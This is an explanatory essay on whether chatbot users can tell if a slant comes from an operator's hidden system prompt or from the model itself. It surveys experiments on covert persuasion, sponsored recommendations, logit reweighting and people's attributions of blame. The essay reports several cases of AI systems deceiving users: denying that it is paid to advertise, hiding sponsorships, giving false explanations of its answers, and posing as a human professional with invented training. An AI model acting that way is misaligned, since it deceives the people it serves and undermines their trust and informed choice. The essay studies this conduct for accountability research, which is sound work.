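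The figure of 22 out of 22 covers very different reactions. One participant said the strategy didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Another concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". The study had no comparison group, and people are likely to see their earlier conversations differently after a researcher shows them a secret profile of themselves, whatever it contains. The sample was also small and recruited through acquaintances, so the study can't establish how common these reactions would be among ordinary users. It does show that people can talk to a chatbot for weeks without working out its instructions, and that they can see the same transcript quite differently once they know them.

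### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The most thorough test of whether a company could change its users' politics by editing a system prompt found very little persuasion, although these experiments might suggest otherwise. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. Registered voters from three US states used it for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups.

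For 1,422 people, the researchers added a paragraph headed "Private confidential goals" to the system prompt. It instructed the model to argue against the person's view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The model was to do so in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. The other participants used the assistant without this paragraph. The researchers had picked 632 of them to have a single conversation, as part of the final survey, with a chatbot that argued openly against their view. About 81% of the 632 took that survey.

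The hidden paragraph moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the participants' opinions varied. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden paragraph would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect on the vote.

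One reason for the weak effect is that the subject rarely arose. The assistant mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the platform to create more openings. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose earlier chats had offered more openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

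These results suggest that a company can expect little from a restrained instruction on a subject its users seldom raise. They apply much less to the pharmacy, where customers come to ask about tablets, or the bookshop, where everyone had come to choose a book. An earlier test on the same platform supports this distinction. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant and gave the model a similar hidden instruction to present social media favorably. Attitudes moved by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times as much as in the main experiment, and part of the effect remained three weeks later.

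The covert group did notice some signs of bias and persuasion. On five-point scales, its members agreed slightly more than the control group that the platform felt biased (by 0.12 points) and was trying to persuade them (by 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, though they trusted it about as much as the control group did. Average differences this small could come from a few people who became quite suspicious or from many who became slightly suspicious. Unlike ordinary chatbot users, participants also knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive material.

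Noticing didn't protect people from persuasion. Participants recognized the open conversation as an attempt to persuade them far more readily than the covert one, yet the open one changed their opinions far more. Similarly, most of the book buyers who had received a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book. The weak effect of the covert arguments also doesn't mean that people recognized their source, because someone who never heard about basic income, or who found two sentences about it unconvincing, would keep the same opinion without suspecting a hidden instruction.

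### Whether anyone named the right source

The experiments differ in which outcomes they can speak to.

| Study | Whether the answer changed | Whether users noticed | Whether users named the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann and colleagues | Measured, by tone and ranking | No users took part | No users took part |
| Tang and colleagues | Measured, by product placements | Asked about brands, ads and the label | Not tested, though some offered a view |
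| Salvi and colleagues | Measured, by how the models described books | Asked about bias and which books | Not tested |
| Yun and colleagues | No comparison without a strategy | Explored in interviews | Touched on in interviews |
| Velez and colleagues | Measured, by mentions of basic income | Asked about bias and persuasion | Not tested |

The best clues about the last column come from remarks people made without being asked who was responsible. One participant who saw ads in Tang and colleagues' experiment wrote that the chatbot "Absolutely was instructed to advertise to me", because most language models don't do that. The participant correctly inferred this by comparing the chatbot with others, which is a rough version of comparing the same model with and without an instruction. Nearly all the participants had used ChatGPT before, so many could have made the same comparison.

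Other participants mistook planted advertisements for honest recommendations. They thought the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because these were popular, trustworthy places to learn. The researchers infer that these participants believed the mentions came from the model's training, but the comment they quote refers only to popularity.

About 18 people asked the chatbot itself about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained, "It LIED to me." The operator may control that answer too, but the complaint was about the chatbot rather than the people who had set it up to advertise.

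The interviews about Day show a similar pattern. The participant who called Day the mastermind had already seen the strategy the researchers gave it, and others kept saying that Day "wanted depth". This may just be a convenient way of talking, as when people say a car doesn't want to start. Participants also took Day's occasional refusals as Day setting its own boundaries. Even Yun and colleagues, who operated Day, could not tell whether those refusals came from Claude's training or from instructions that Anthropic had added.

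Where researchers did use a questionnaire, the wording often made it impossible to tell whether participants attributed bias to the model or to its operator. Velez and colleagues asked whether "[our platform] felt biased". A participant who agreed might have been thinking of DeepSeek, of Claude or of the university researchers who ran the service. In the bookshop experiment, participants who noticed bias had to say which books the chatbot had favored, which they could answer correctly while believing that GPT-5.2 itself liked those books.

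Users also can't safely assume that an operator is behind every slant they notice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) tested six models on 220 contested questions, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. The experimenters first made each model choose a side and then measured how far that choice affected its other answers. The models could argue for either side almost equally well on request, but when they gave advice, they steered it toward the side they had chosen. A user who blamed the operator for that advice would be making the opposite mistake from the participants who mistook the ads in Tang and colleagues' study for honest recommendations.

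A direct test of misattribution would show two groups the same slanted answers, produced by a system prompt for one group and by the model's training alone for the other. Participants would then say who they thought was responsible: the company running the chatbot, the company that trained the model, or someone else. If both groups gave the same answers about who was responsible, people would be judging by something other than the real source. None of these experiments made that comparison, so how often users blame the wrong party remains unmeasured.

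## Why a chatbot's answers do not show which layer produced them

Suppose a customer asks the pharmacy's assistant for an allergy tablet a hundred times, and it names the store brand in 80 answers. The customer has good evidence of a slant but can't tell whether the chain's instructions or the model's training produced it. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls this the *Inference Attribution Problem* ("inference" means running a trained model to get answers). Camargo proves that for one kind of intervention, no number of answers can show which of the two caused the slant.

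### The proof

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities. The model as trained gives a possible next token *w* the probability *P*(*w* | *x*), where *x* is the conversation so far. A company running the model can add numbers to the logits before the software picks a token. Camargo calls a rule for doing this an *inference policy*.

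Let *Q*(*w* | *x*) be the probabilities the company would prefer. Camargo's proposition is that some inference policy turns *P* into exactly *Q*, provided *Q* gives no probability to tokens impossible under *P*.

To prove this, let the policy add log(*Q*/*P*) to each token's logit. Adding a number to a logit multiplies the token's probability by the exponential of that number, so the new probability is

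*P* × exp(log(*Q*/*P*)) = *P* × *Q*/*P* = *Q*.

Normally the software would then have to rescale the results to add up to one, but the probabilities in *Q* already do. A different model that learned the probabilities *Q* directly in training, and ran with no policy, would give each answer as often as the first system does. Users therefore couldn't tell from the answers which system they were using.

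Suppose the base model is equally likely to name the pharmacy chain's store brand or a rival, and the chain wants the chatbot to name the store brand 80% of the time.

| Product named | Base model (*P*) | Multiplier (*Q*/*P*) | What customers get (*Q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store brand | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Rival | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A model trained to name the store brand with probability 0.8 would give customers the same answers without a multiplier. Reweighting can't make an impossible token possible, so it can't introduce a product the base model would never name. This rarely matters in practice, because the standard formula for converting logits to probabilities gives every token at least a tiny probability.

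Bayes' rule shows what the customer should conclude from the hundred answers:

odds after the answers = odds before × Pr(answers | steered model) / Pr(answers | trained model).

Under both explanations, the probability of the store brand is 0.8, so 80 such answers out of 100 are equally probable under each and the fraction equals one. A customer who was 70% confident that the chain was responsible should still be 70% confident, and another thousand answers wouldn't change that. The answers are still strong evidence that there is a slant, because they are over 200 million times more probable under an 80–20 split than under a 50–50 one. Camargo summarizes this as the difference between detection and attribution.

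Although the answer fits both explanations equally well, the customer may reasonably suspect the chain from the start. The chain profits from its store brand, and a developer has little reason to train a general-purpose model to favor one chain's tablets. But that suspicion comes from knowing how shops make money, and it helps less when either company might have wanted the behavior, as with a cautious answer about combining two medicines.

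### Does the proof apply to system prompts?

The pharmacy chain wrote an instruction and did not edit the logits. Camargo extends the result "conceptually" to hidden prompts, retrieved documents and other layers, but proves it only for logits. A prompt may not be able to produce every distribution. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) gives a mathematical example in which no prompt, however long, can make a model reproduce two training examples exactly, but adjusting its weights (the numbers set during training) can.

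In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) used an automated search for prompts that would make four fairly small models, including GPT-2, produce chosen token probabilities. The search did worst when the target probabilities were neither concentrated on a few tokens nor spread almost evenly. It did better when the target came from a language model, even a different one, which suggests that realistic targets are among the easier ones. Some prompts also have only a partial effect on larger models. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to serve only the customer or only the booking company, many did so more often, but far from always. Other wordings might have had a larger effect.

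The analogy is stronger in the other direction, because a developer can train a model to imitate a prompted one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) introduced this as "context distillation". Training adjusts the unprompted model until its output probabilities are close to those of the prompted model. *Prompt Baking* (2024) describes a similar technique, and *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) applies one to medical and safety system prompts on small Qwen and Llama models. The imitation is approximate, so enough questions might reveal a difference. Still, a developer could train the chain's instruction into a custom model, and customers would get nearly the same assistant with an empty system prompt.

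Camargo offers no evidence that any major provider secretly alters logits for political or commercial ends. The argument is about what a chatbot's answers can prove, and it applies equally to a company that has never done so.

### Running the model without the instruction

The pharmacy chain can tell whether its instruction or the model itself produced an answer by running the same model with and without the instruction. An outsider can only approximate this test by sending the same questions to the model through its developer's programming interface (API). To do so, the outsider must know the exact model version the assistant uses and what else sits between the model and the customer.

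Even for famous products, outsiders can't closely match the chatbot to the API. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put the same test questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their chat websites and through the closest matching APIs. They turned off memory and, where possible, web search, and sent each question to both within seconds. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The largest gap, 28.4 points, was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a test of whether a model takes the user's side regardless of who was in the wrong.

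The researchers then added system prompts that had circulated publicly for five of the seven systems. This made the APIs' answers about as inconsistent from one run to the next as the websites' answers. But the average accuracy gap, ignoring direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each website ran the same version of the model as the API, and the circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The remaining gap could therefore come from the model, the real prompt or some other layer.

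A correction that works for one model version may fail for the next. *Challenges of Auditing* (2026) compared health answers from an API with those from ChatGPT, and several differences reversed when the underlying GPT model changed. Many updates are not announced, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, so a test run in March may not describe the model with the same name in June.

Hidden additions like the one Willison found in GPT-5 also make it harder to tell which layer produced an answer. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent models a one-line question with no system prompt and checked how many input tokens were billed. The count was 12 for GPT-4o and 1,247 for Grok 4.7. On every later call, most of the extra tokens came from a stored copy, so the added text was probably the same each time, but Parikh couldn't see it. GPT-5 and three later models gave the correct date with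 no extra tokens billed, while GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models did not. Parikh used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, so either OpenRouter or the developers could have added the text.

### Comparing products and copies

A customer could also compare several products that run on the same model. If only the pharmacy's assistant favors the chain's tablets, the cause is probably something in the chain's configuration, such as its prompt or catalog. If a recipe app and a travel agent on the same model favor them too, the cause is more likely to be the model or its developer. This comparison can mislead when the operators have similar motives. If five shops each instruct their assistant to promote the shop's own goods, someone who tries all five might conclude that the model tends to push products even without instructions.

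The customer would also have to know that the products share a model. Parikh's method checks this by asking for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a poet", since models differ in the answers they give most often. With forty answers, it identified the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. A system prompt lowered the accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and a pharmacy assistant that declined to discuss poets would give the method no answers to compare. The method also matches any model missing from its reference set to the most similar one in the set.

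Parikh found a real example of Camargo's tie in an audit of 96 services offering open models. One service advertised Kimi K2.5 but answered like its predecessor, Kimi K2. Kimi K2.5 at other providers also answered like Kimi K2 when Parikh switched off its reasoning mode. The service could have been running the old model under the new name or the new model with a different setting. Parikh thinks the setting is more likely but acknowledges that the answers fit both explanations.

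In another case, Parikh had evidence beyond the answers to the one-word questions. A service advertising Llama 4 Maverick answered like Google's Gemma 4, and the token counts it billed for three different messages exactly matched Gemma 4's. Parikh concluded that the service was running Gemma 4. The provider said it served Meta's official release of Llama 4 Maverick but did not explain the token counts. Such mislabeling may be more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited three and found signs that some of their services were not running the models they named.

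Statistical tests can compare a service with a trusted copy of the model it claims to run, as in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). These tests are good at detecting differences but not at identifying their cause. For example, the test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) counts fine-tuning, an added prompt and a complete replacement of the model all as departures from the declared model.

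### Open weights, logs and audits

Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, without any of the outer layers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) did this with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that avoids certain political subjects. They collected about 10,000 questions that R1 censored but that three other models did not flag as harmful. R1 usually responded with a standard pro-government statement and sometimes with a refusal. A filter on DeepSeek's website can't fully explain these responses, because they came from a private copy.

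A study that reaches models only through online services can't show that a behavior comes from the model itself. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models discuss Taiwan's sovereignty, and Qwen3 Max returned error codes for some sensitive questions. This suggests that a filter blocked those questions before they reached the model, but the paper acknowledges that it may not fully separate the effects of such filters from those of training. Tests on private copies of a model, however, can't show how much the online product adds.

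Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends comparing a model before and after fine-tuning while keeping any outside filters the same. With a closed model like GPT-5, usually only the developer can do this. Lin also warns against thinking of trained caution as a removable filter over a neutral core, because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

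Privileged access could supply the missing information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats "black-box" access, which lets an auditor see only what a system produces, as the minimum for an informative audit. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more. In the pharmacy example, black-box testing may be enough for a regulator who wants to know whether the assistant misleads customers, but a regulator who wants to know which company caused the misleading answers needs the prompts, the model version and the filter settings.

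Logs of the text that reached the model would help, but the chain's logs may not include messages that the developer added. They could also be incomplete or false. Technical attestation, a cryptographic record of the software that ran, is meant to address this problem. Even if a log can show that an instruction was present, the auditor still has to rerun the model without it to learn whether it made a difference. Prompt extraction, getting a chatbot to reveal its hidden prompt, has the same limitation, and Camargo notes that a policy acting on logits adds no text to extract.

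### Asking the chatbot

If the customer asks the assistant whether someone told it to recommend the store brand, the reply comes from the same deployed system, so an instruction that makes it favor the brand can also make it deny having been told to. In the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues instructed the covert version of their chatbot never to disclose that any products were sponsored.

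Models also omit information when nobody asks about it. In another of Wu and colleagues' experiments, customers asked models to book a particular flight, and the models often suggested a sponsored alternative. On average, the models didn't mention the sponsorship in 65% of those suggestions, and Claude 4.5 Opus didn't mention it in 98%.

Models can give false explanations even when nobody has told them to hide anything. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning that three open models write before they answer, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists because pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name. When the researchers asked why an item was missing, the models acknowledged mild reasons like this one between 14% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. They acknowledged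 openly hateful reasons in at most 18% of cases, and otherwise tended to offer unrelated explanations, such as wanting a diversity of fields. These rates may not apply to system prompts, because in a small case study a model treated the same kind of hint as its own decision only when the researchers put it in the reasoning.

Asking a model about its general tendencies isn't much better. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) had models predict how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, then compared the predictions with measured behavior. The average correlation was 0.04, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Larger models were not clearly better at predicting their own behavior. Models also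 reported less harmful behavior when asked about themselves.

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), however, cites experiments by Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuned models could describe their learned behavior without having been trained to do so. A strong, deliberately instilled trait may be easier for a model to report than the ordinary tendencies Blandfort and Pawar measured. If so, a model with a heavily trained preference for the store brand might report it, but a model's failure to report such a preference would be weak evidence that it had none.

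Models' answers about who made them are also unreliable. In *Just Ask* (2026), 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) lists a case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, asked in Chinese, identified itself as a Baidu model. A correct answer may come from the prompt rather than training, since the ChatGPT prompt reproduced in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) begins with the model's name and developer. Self-reports can still support other evidence. The service that Parikh identified as Gemma 4 gave that name in two of three replies, but Parikh also relied on the bills.

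Operators can affect whether a model mentions that it is an AI. In *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Diep (2025) asked sixteen open models questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. With a neutral system prompt or none, they acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers. When the prompt gave them a human profession, such as neurosurgeon or financial advisor, the figure fell to 36.2%, and some described medical training they never had. Diep didn't ask them directly whether they were AIs, which might have produced more admissions. Adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the rate from 22.7% to 66.6%, whereas a general instruction to prioritize honesty raised it only to 26.2%. A customer talking to a pharmacy's chatbot that has a human name and a professional manner can't see whether the pharmacy's prompt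 includes such a sentence.

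## How people decide whose values they are meeting

A customer of the pharmacy chain can't run the assistant without the chain's instructions, and seldom has a reason to try. The customer will probably still form an opinion about who is being helpful, evasive or greedy. Long before language models existed, psychologists studied how people make such judgments about other people, and later about computers and robots.

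### The machine as the source

*Source orientation* means whom people think they are dealing with when a machine addresses them. Someone who is polite to a computer might be responding to the computer itself or, through it, to the people who programmed it. *Source orientation in human-computer interaction* (Sundar and Nass, 2000) tested these two explanations against each other. In the first study, all participants had the same interaction with a computer, but the researchers told one group that they were dealing with a computer and the other that they were dealing with the programmers of its software.

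Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source. In their first study, people who were told they were dealing with a programmer responded differently from those who were not. If people normally had the programmers in mind, the two groups should have responded alike. The second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and again the groups differed.

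The experiments show that people don't by default treat a computer as they would treat the humans behind it, but not that people think the computer decides anything. A participant could respond socially to the computer and still say, if asked, that somebody wrote the program. Both of the human sources were also individuals. No participant was told that one company had built the software and another had configured it, so the result doesn't indicate which company users would think of if they did consider who was behind the computer.

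Users may also mistake a customer-service chatbot for a person. In November 2019, interviewers in the Netherlands had 24 people aged 18 to 78 try chatbots run by companies and public bodies, then asked them who or what had answered. Two women, aged 67 and 78, thought it was a human employee. One of them had used a police chatbot called Wout and thought it was a police officer. The other 22 concluded that the source was automated, but variously described it as a robot or digital assistant, algorithms, or a server. They could tell mostly from the speed of the replies, and also from stock answers that missed the question.

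When these people described the answers, they often used the chatbot's name or called it "he" or "she", even if they had just said it was a computer. When discussing why a chatbot had a human name or picture, several switched to "they", meaning the company. So one person can have two sources in mind, and the topic may determine which one they mention. The pharmacy's customer might say that "they" gave the assistant a cheerful name but that the assistant itself recommended the store brand, although the chain decided both.

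### Reading opinions into assigned words

People also have to judge whether a speaker's words reflect the speaker's own views. *Correspondence bias* is the tendency to explain behavior by a person's character even when the situation accounts for it. The classic demonstration is *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967), in which 51 Duke University students read an essay of about 200 words on Fidel Castro's Cuba, supposedly another student's answer in a political science exam. The exam question, printed with the essay, either let the writer choose a side or assigned one.

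The Duke students then estimated the writer's true attitude by predicting how the writer would respond to ten statements about Castro and Cuba. Total scores could range from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favorable).

| How the writer came to the position | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose it | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The exam question assigned it | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

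Knowing that the essays were assigned only halved the difference between the scores readers gave the two writers. Readers who treated an assigned essay as no evidence of its writer's views would have scored both writers the same. Jones and Harris concluded that people take such constraints into account, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

Estimates varied far more among the ten students who read the assigned pro-Castro essay than in any other group. Some seem to have taken the essay at face value, while others almost ignored it. Jones and Harris also worried that some students hadn't noticed or believed that the position was assigned, so in a second experiment they presented the essay as a draft for a college debate, where speakers often defend positions they don't hold. Students still tended to attribute the essay's position to its writer.

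In one study, when a writer was told to argue for one side but produced a balanced essay, readers inferred that the writer opposed that side. Similarly, a customer might know that a pharmacy's chatbot has instructions to promote the store brand. If the chatbot does so with several caveats, the customer might conclude that the model privately disapproves, but the caveats could just as well come from another line of the same prompt.

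Most customers know less than the Duke students did, since nobody tells them the chatbot has been given instructions. If the result also applies to chatbots, telling them would reduce the mistake but not eliminate it.

### A robot with opinions and a robot with bad manners

Robots offer a closer comparison, because people know that somebody programs them. *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022) adapted the Castro experiment for 231 American adults. Each participant watched either a graduate assistant or Pepper, a humanoid robot, give a one-minute speech for or against legalizing medical marijuana. Participants were told either that the speaker had chosen the position or that it had been assigned. They then rated the speaker's true attitude from 1 (opposes legalization) to 7 (supports it).

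When the position was assigned, participants rated the human's attitude at an average of 5.31 after a speech in favor and 4.00 after a speech against, a gap of 1.3 points. They rated the robot's at 5.63 and 2.48, a gap of 3.2. When the robot had supposedly chosen its own position, the gap was 3.3, so learning that someone else had picked the robot's side made almost no difference to what people thought it believed. Participants were also more confident about the robot's attitude than about the human's.

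This looks like an extreme correspondence bias, but Edwards and Edwards hesitate to call it an error. A person may privately disagree with a speech they were assigned, but a robot presumably has no private opinion that could conflict with its program. Participants may have meant that the program was the robot's attitude. Similarly, a customer who says "the AI prefers the store brand" is right if they mean the pharmacy's assistant as the chain has configured it. The statement becomes a misattribution when the customer applies it to the underlying model and expects a recipe app built on the same model to share the preference.

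In *The Fundamental Attribution Error in Human-Robot Interaction*, Horstmann and Krämer (2022) asked whom to blame, which Edwards and Edwards had not. The error in the title is a broader name for much the same bias. Their 394 participants watched a short video about soil, then took a quiz from the robot Pepper, with questions chosen to be hard, such as how big grains of sand are. Participants were watching recordings of Pepper but believed it was live. Five times during the quiz, Pepper either praised them warmly or insulted them, with one insult beginning, "I am impressed by how bad you are at this."

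About half of the participants had read that Pepper decided freely what to say. The rest had read that a human programmer had specified the feedback in advance and that Pepper had no choice. The researchers also described Pepper as either a future assistant to people or a future competitor, but this difference had little effect.

| Rating, from 1 to 5 | Pepper "decided freely" | A programmer wrote the feedback |
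|---|---|---|
| Pepper's responsibility for the feedback | 1.97 | 1.48 |
| Pepper's agency (control over its actions) | 2.43 | 1.90 |

The explanation changed both ratings in the expected direction, but people held the robot largely blameless in either case. Their feelings about the robot depended on its feedback. They rated Pepper's sociability, based on adjectives such as "cold" and "warm", at 3.88 after praise and 2.27 after insults, and their enjoyment of the conversation at 3.46 and 2.14. Knowing that a programmer had written the insults did not significantly raise these ratings.

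Horstmann and Krämer take this as a sign of the attribution error, since people seemed to hold the robot's scripted behavior against it. That reading is open to doubt, because people can call a letter rude without thinking that the paper it is written on meant any harm, and an insult is unpleasant whoever wrote it. The responsibility ratings are more direct evidence, and they suggest that people can identify the right source when someone tells them what it is.

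Whether people like a chatbot still matters, even if it is weak evidence of whom they blame. A customer of the pharmacy might agree, on reflection, that the chain is responsible for the sales pitch, but still come away disliking chatbots. That dislike could affect a company that had nothing to do with the pitch.

The two robot experiments also produced different results on how much people liked the robot. Edwards and Edwards found that people thought better of the robot when its unpopular speech was assigned (4.71 out of 7) than when it was chosen (3.91). Horstmann and Krämer's participants made no such allowance, perhaps because the robot had insulted them personally. If so, an explanation may help least when the user is the one the chatbot has treated badly.

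### Whom people blame for a manipulative chatbot

The most relevant evidence on language models comes from *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2026), for which Shi, Xiao and colleagues interviewed 34 regular users aged 18 to 29 about "dark patterns", meaning behavior that steers users toward things they might not otherwise believe or do. Each participant read 11 short scenarios, each with one manipulative and one neutral chatbot reply. The interviewer asked whether either reply felt manipulative, explained the pattern to anyone who had missed it, and later asked who was responsible.

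The answers depended on the scenario.

| What the chatbot did | Blamed the company | Blamed the model | Blamed the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posed as a licensed counselor | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Listed academic references that were probably invented | 11 | 13 | 2 |

Participants seem to have inferred the likely cause of a behavior from the kind of behavior it was. A fake counseling license is hard to explain as an accident, and one participant said that "the company should be responsible for this kind of design". Invented references look more like a malfunction, and a participant said of them that "the model itself might have bias". When a chatbot praised the user excessively, six people blamed the user for believing it.

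This rule of thumb is sensible, but an operator's instruction can look like a malfunction. If the pharmacy's assistant says it has no information about other shops' prices, a customer may blame the limits of the technology, even though the chain told the assistant to withhold those prices. The customer is more likely to attribute an unprompted advertisement to the company. Users may therefore attribute an operator's instructions to the model mostly when the resulting behavior looks like incompetence.

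Shi and colleagues also report that participants more often blamed the model or the user when they hadn't noticed a pattern or had thought it was normal. This would matter if true, since hidden instructions usually go unnoticed. But the claim is best treated as an impression from the interviews, because the paper supports it with quotations rather than a count, and its figures for who noticed the subtler patterns are inconsistent. It reports in one place that 17 of the 34 recognized the flattery, but elsewhere calculates a percentage from 25 who did.

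The 22 people who blamed a company and the low responsibility ratings that Pepper received are evidence that users don't see every chatbot as an independent agent with its own values. Some of Shi and colleagues' participants spoke of the model as if it wanted to persuade them, while others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group said that it had no inner life but then described it as caring or disappointed. People who talk this way may not mean it literally, so counting how often users say a chatbot "wants" something would exaggerate how many of them blame the chatbot.

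However, ordinary users may be slower to blame a company than these interviews suggest, because they may not notice the sales pitch in the first place. In one of Shi and colleagues' scenarios, a user asked what color of light helps with sleep, and the chatbot added a list of products to buy. 31 of the 34 participants recognized this as manipulative. In Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, most people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed no bias. Shi and colleagues' participants saw a neutral reply next to the manipulative one, and an interviewer asked them about manipulation, while the book buyers had neither form of help.

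"The company" is also an ambiguous answer, because Shi and colleagues used one category for the organization that created the model and the one that deployed it. If the pharmacy's customer blames "the company", that could mean the pharmacy chain or the model developer, and only one of these is correct. The researchers also wrote both replies, basing the manipulative ones on real incidents, so the scenarios had no correct answer to compare with. The interviews therefore show where people place blame, but can't be used to measure how often they blame the wrong party.

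Companies can make it even less clear who is responsible. One participant held both the model and the company responsible, but thought a disclaimer put the company in a "grey area". Another said, "I don't know who to blame". Shi and colleagues argue that human organizations should be held responsible whatever users think, which is partly a legal question.

### Names, brands and personas

Without other information, people may use a chatbot's name and manner to guess whose values it expresses. Anyone who follows the news will associate "ChatGPT" with OpenAI. If the assistant on a pharmacy chain's website has a human first name, that name identifies neither the chain nor the model's developer, though the chain's logo at the top of the page might suggest the chain.

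For an experiment on how conversations with language models change people's views on policy, *DeliberationBench* (2026) used a system prompt that forbade the model to disclose its name or company, to keep people's existing attitudes toward AI brands from affecting their reactions. This was a sensible precaution, but it assumes that brands have an effect and isn't evidence that they do.

An operator that hides which model it uses, as OpenAI allowed with Fred, creates the same condition outside the laboratory. Users who don't know that Fred runs on GPT-4 can't blame GPT-4 in particular for Fred's faults. If they blame the technology at all, they can only blame "AI" in general, and so hold every developer responsible for one operator's choices.

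A persona can also affect how much of a mind people see in a chatbot. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) compared videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and found that the companion version affected which capacities viewers attributed to the models. Someone who thinks a chatbot can want things will presumably find it easier to believe that it wanted to sell a particular tablet. Several people who had talked for weeks to Day, the companion chatbot with a hidden strategy, spoke of it as if it wanted things. Whether seeing a mind in a chatbot makes people more likely to blame it still needs to be tested.

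A persona can even appear to oppose the company that made it. *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, by Nass and Yen, describes a redesign of Clippy, Microsoft's unpopular animated paper clip that offered help in Office. Nass had looked for simple tactics that unpopular people use to make friends, and decided that the most powerful was to find a scapegoat. The new Clippy asked whether its suggestion had been useful. If the user clicked "no", it said this made it really angry and proposed complaining to Microsoft.

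The pharmacy chain could do something similar in the other direction. Its assistant could apologize that "AI models like me" can't compare prices, which would shift the blame for the chain's own rule onto the model developer.

Chatbots often make such statements when they apologize. In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) asked 162 people to choose between apologies a chatbot might make for a mistake. People generally preferred apologies that explained what had gone wrong, although for a sexist piece of career advice they favored ones that acknowledged the hurt. One apology for the career advice blamed "societal biases that are present in my training set". Users cannot check whether training was really the cause. If an operator's instruction had caused the mistake, this popular kind of apology would teach users to blame the wrong party.

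How human a chatbot seems may determine which explanations for its mistakes work. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a finding by Kim and Song that humanlike agents restored trust better when they attributed a mistake to themselves, while machinelike agents did better when they blamed outside causes. This suggests that people expect a humanlike chatbot to take responsibility for its behavior. A shop operating a chatbot with a face and a first name might then find that "it was my mistake" satisfies customers better than "the shop told me to", even when the shop's instructions caused the mistake.

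### From robots to today's chatbots

Current chatbots differ from these robots and older computers in ways that could increase or reduce misattribution. Pepper's body and face make it the obvious actor in the room. The pharmacy's assistant is a text box on a page with the chain's name on it, which may remind customers of the chain.

On the other hand, the Dutch interviewees recognized automation partly by its stock answers, and many guessed that the chatbot was matching keywords. If a program only looks up an answer, a person must have written it. The pharmacy's assistant is a language model that composes a new sentence for each customer, so its answers can more plausibly be attributed to the model itself, and the stock answers have mostly gone. Users might therefore be expected to blame the model more, but nobody has compared the two kinds of chatbot on this.

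Horstmann and Krämer gave their participants only two possibilities, that Pepper's feedback was free or that it was scripted word for word. The pharmacy chain's chatbot falls somewhere in between, because the chain sets a direction and the model chooses the words. Horstmann and Krämer cite an experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people blamed a robot more when it displayed more autonomy. Chatbots that plan and carry out tasks unaided might therefore attract more blame than ones that only answer questions.

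The participants' ages are another limitation. Everyone in Shi and colleagues' study was under 30, and Horstmann and Krämer's participants were about 30 on average. The two Dutch interviewees who thought they had dealt with a human were both over 65. Younger and more experienced users may be better at recognizing the people behind the machine.

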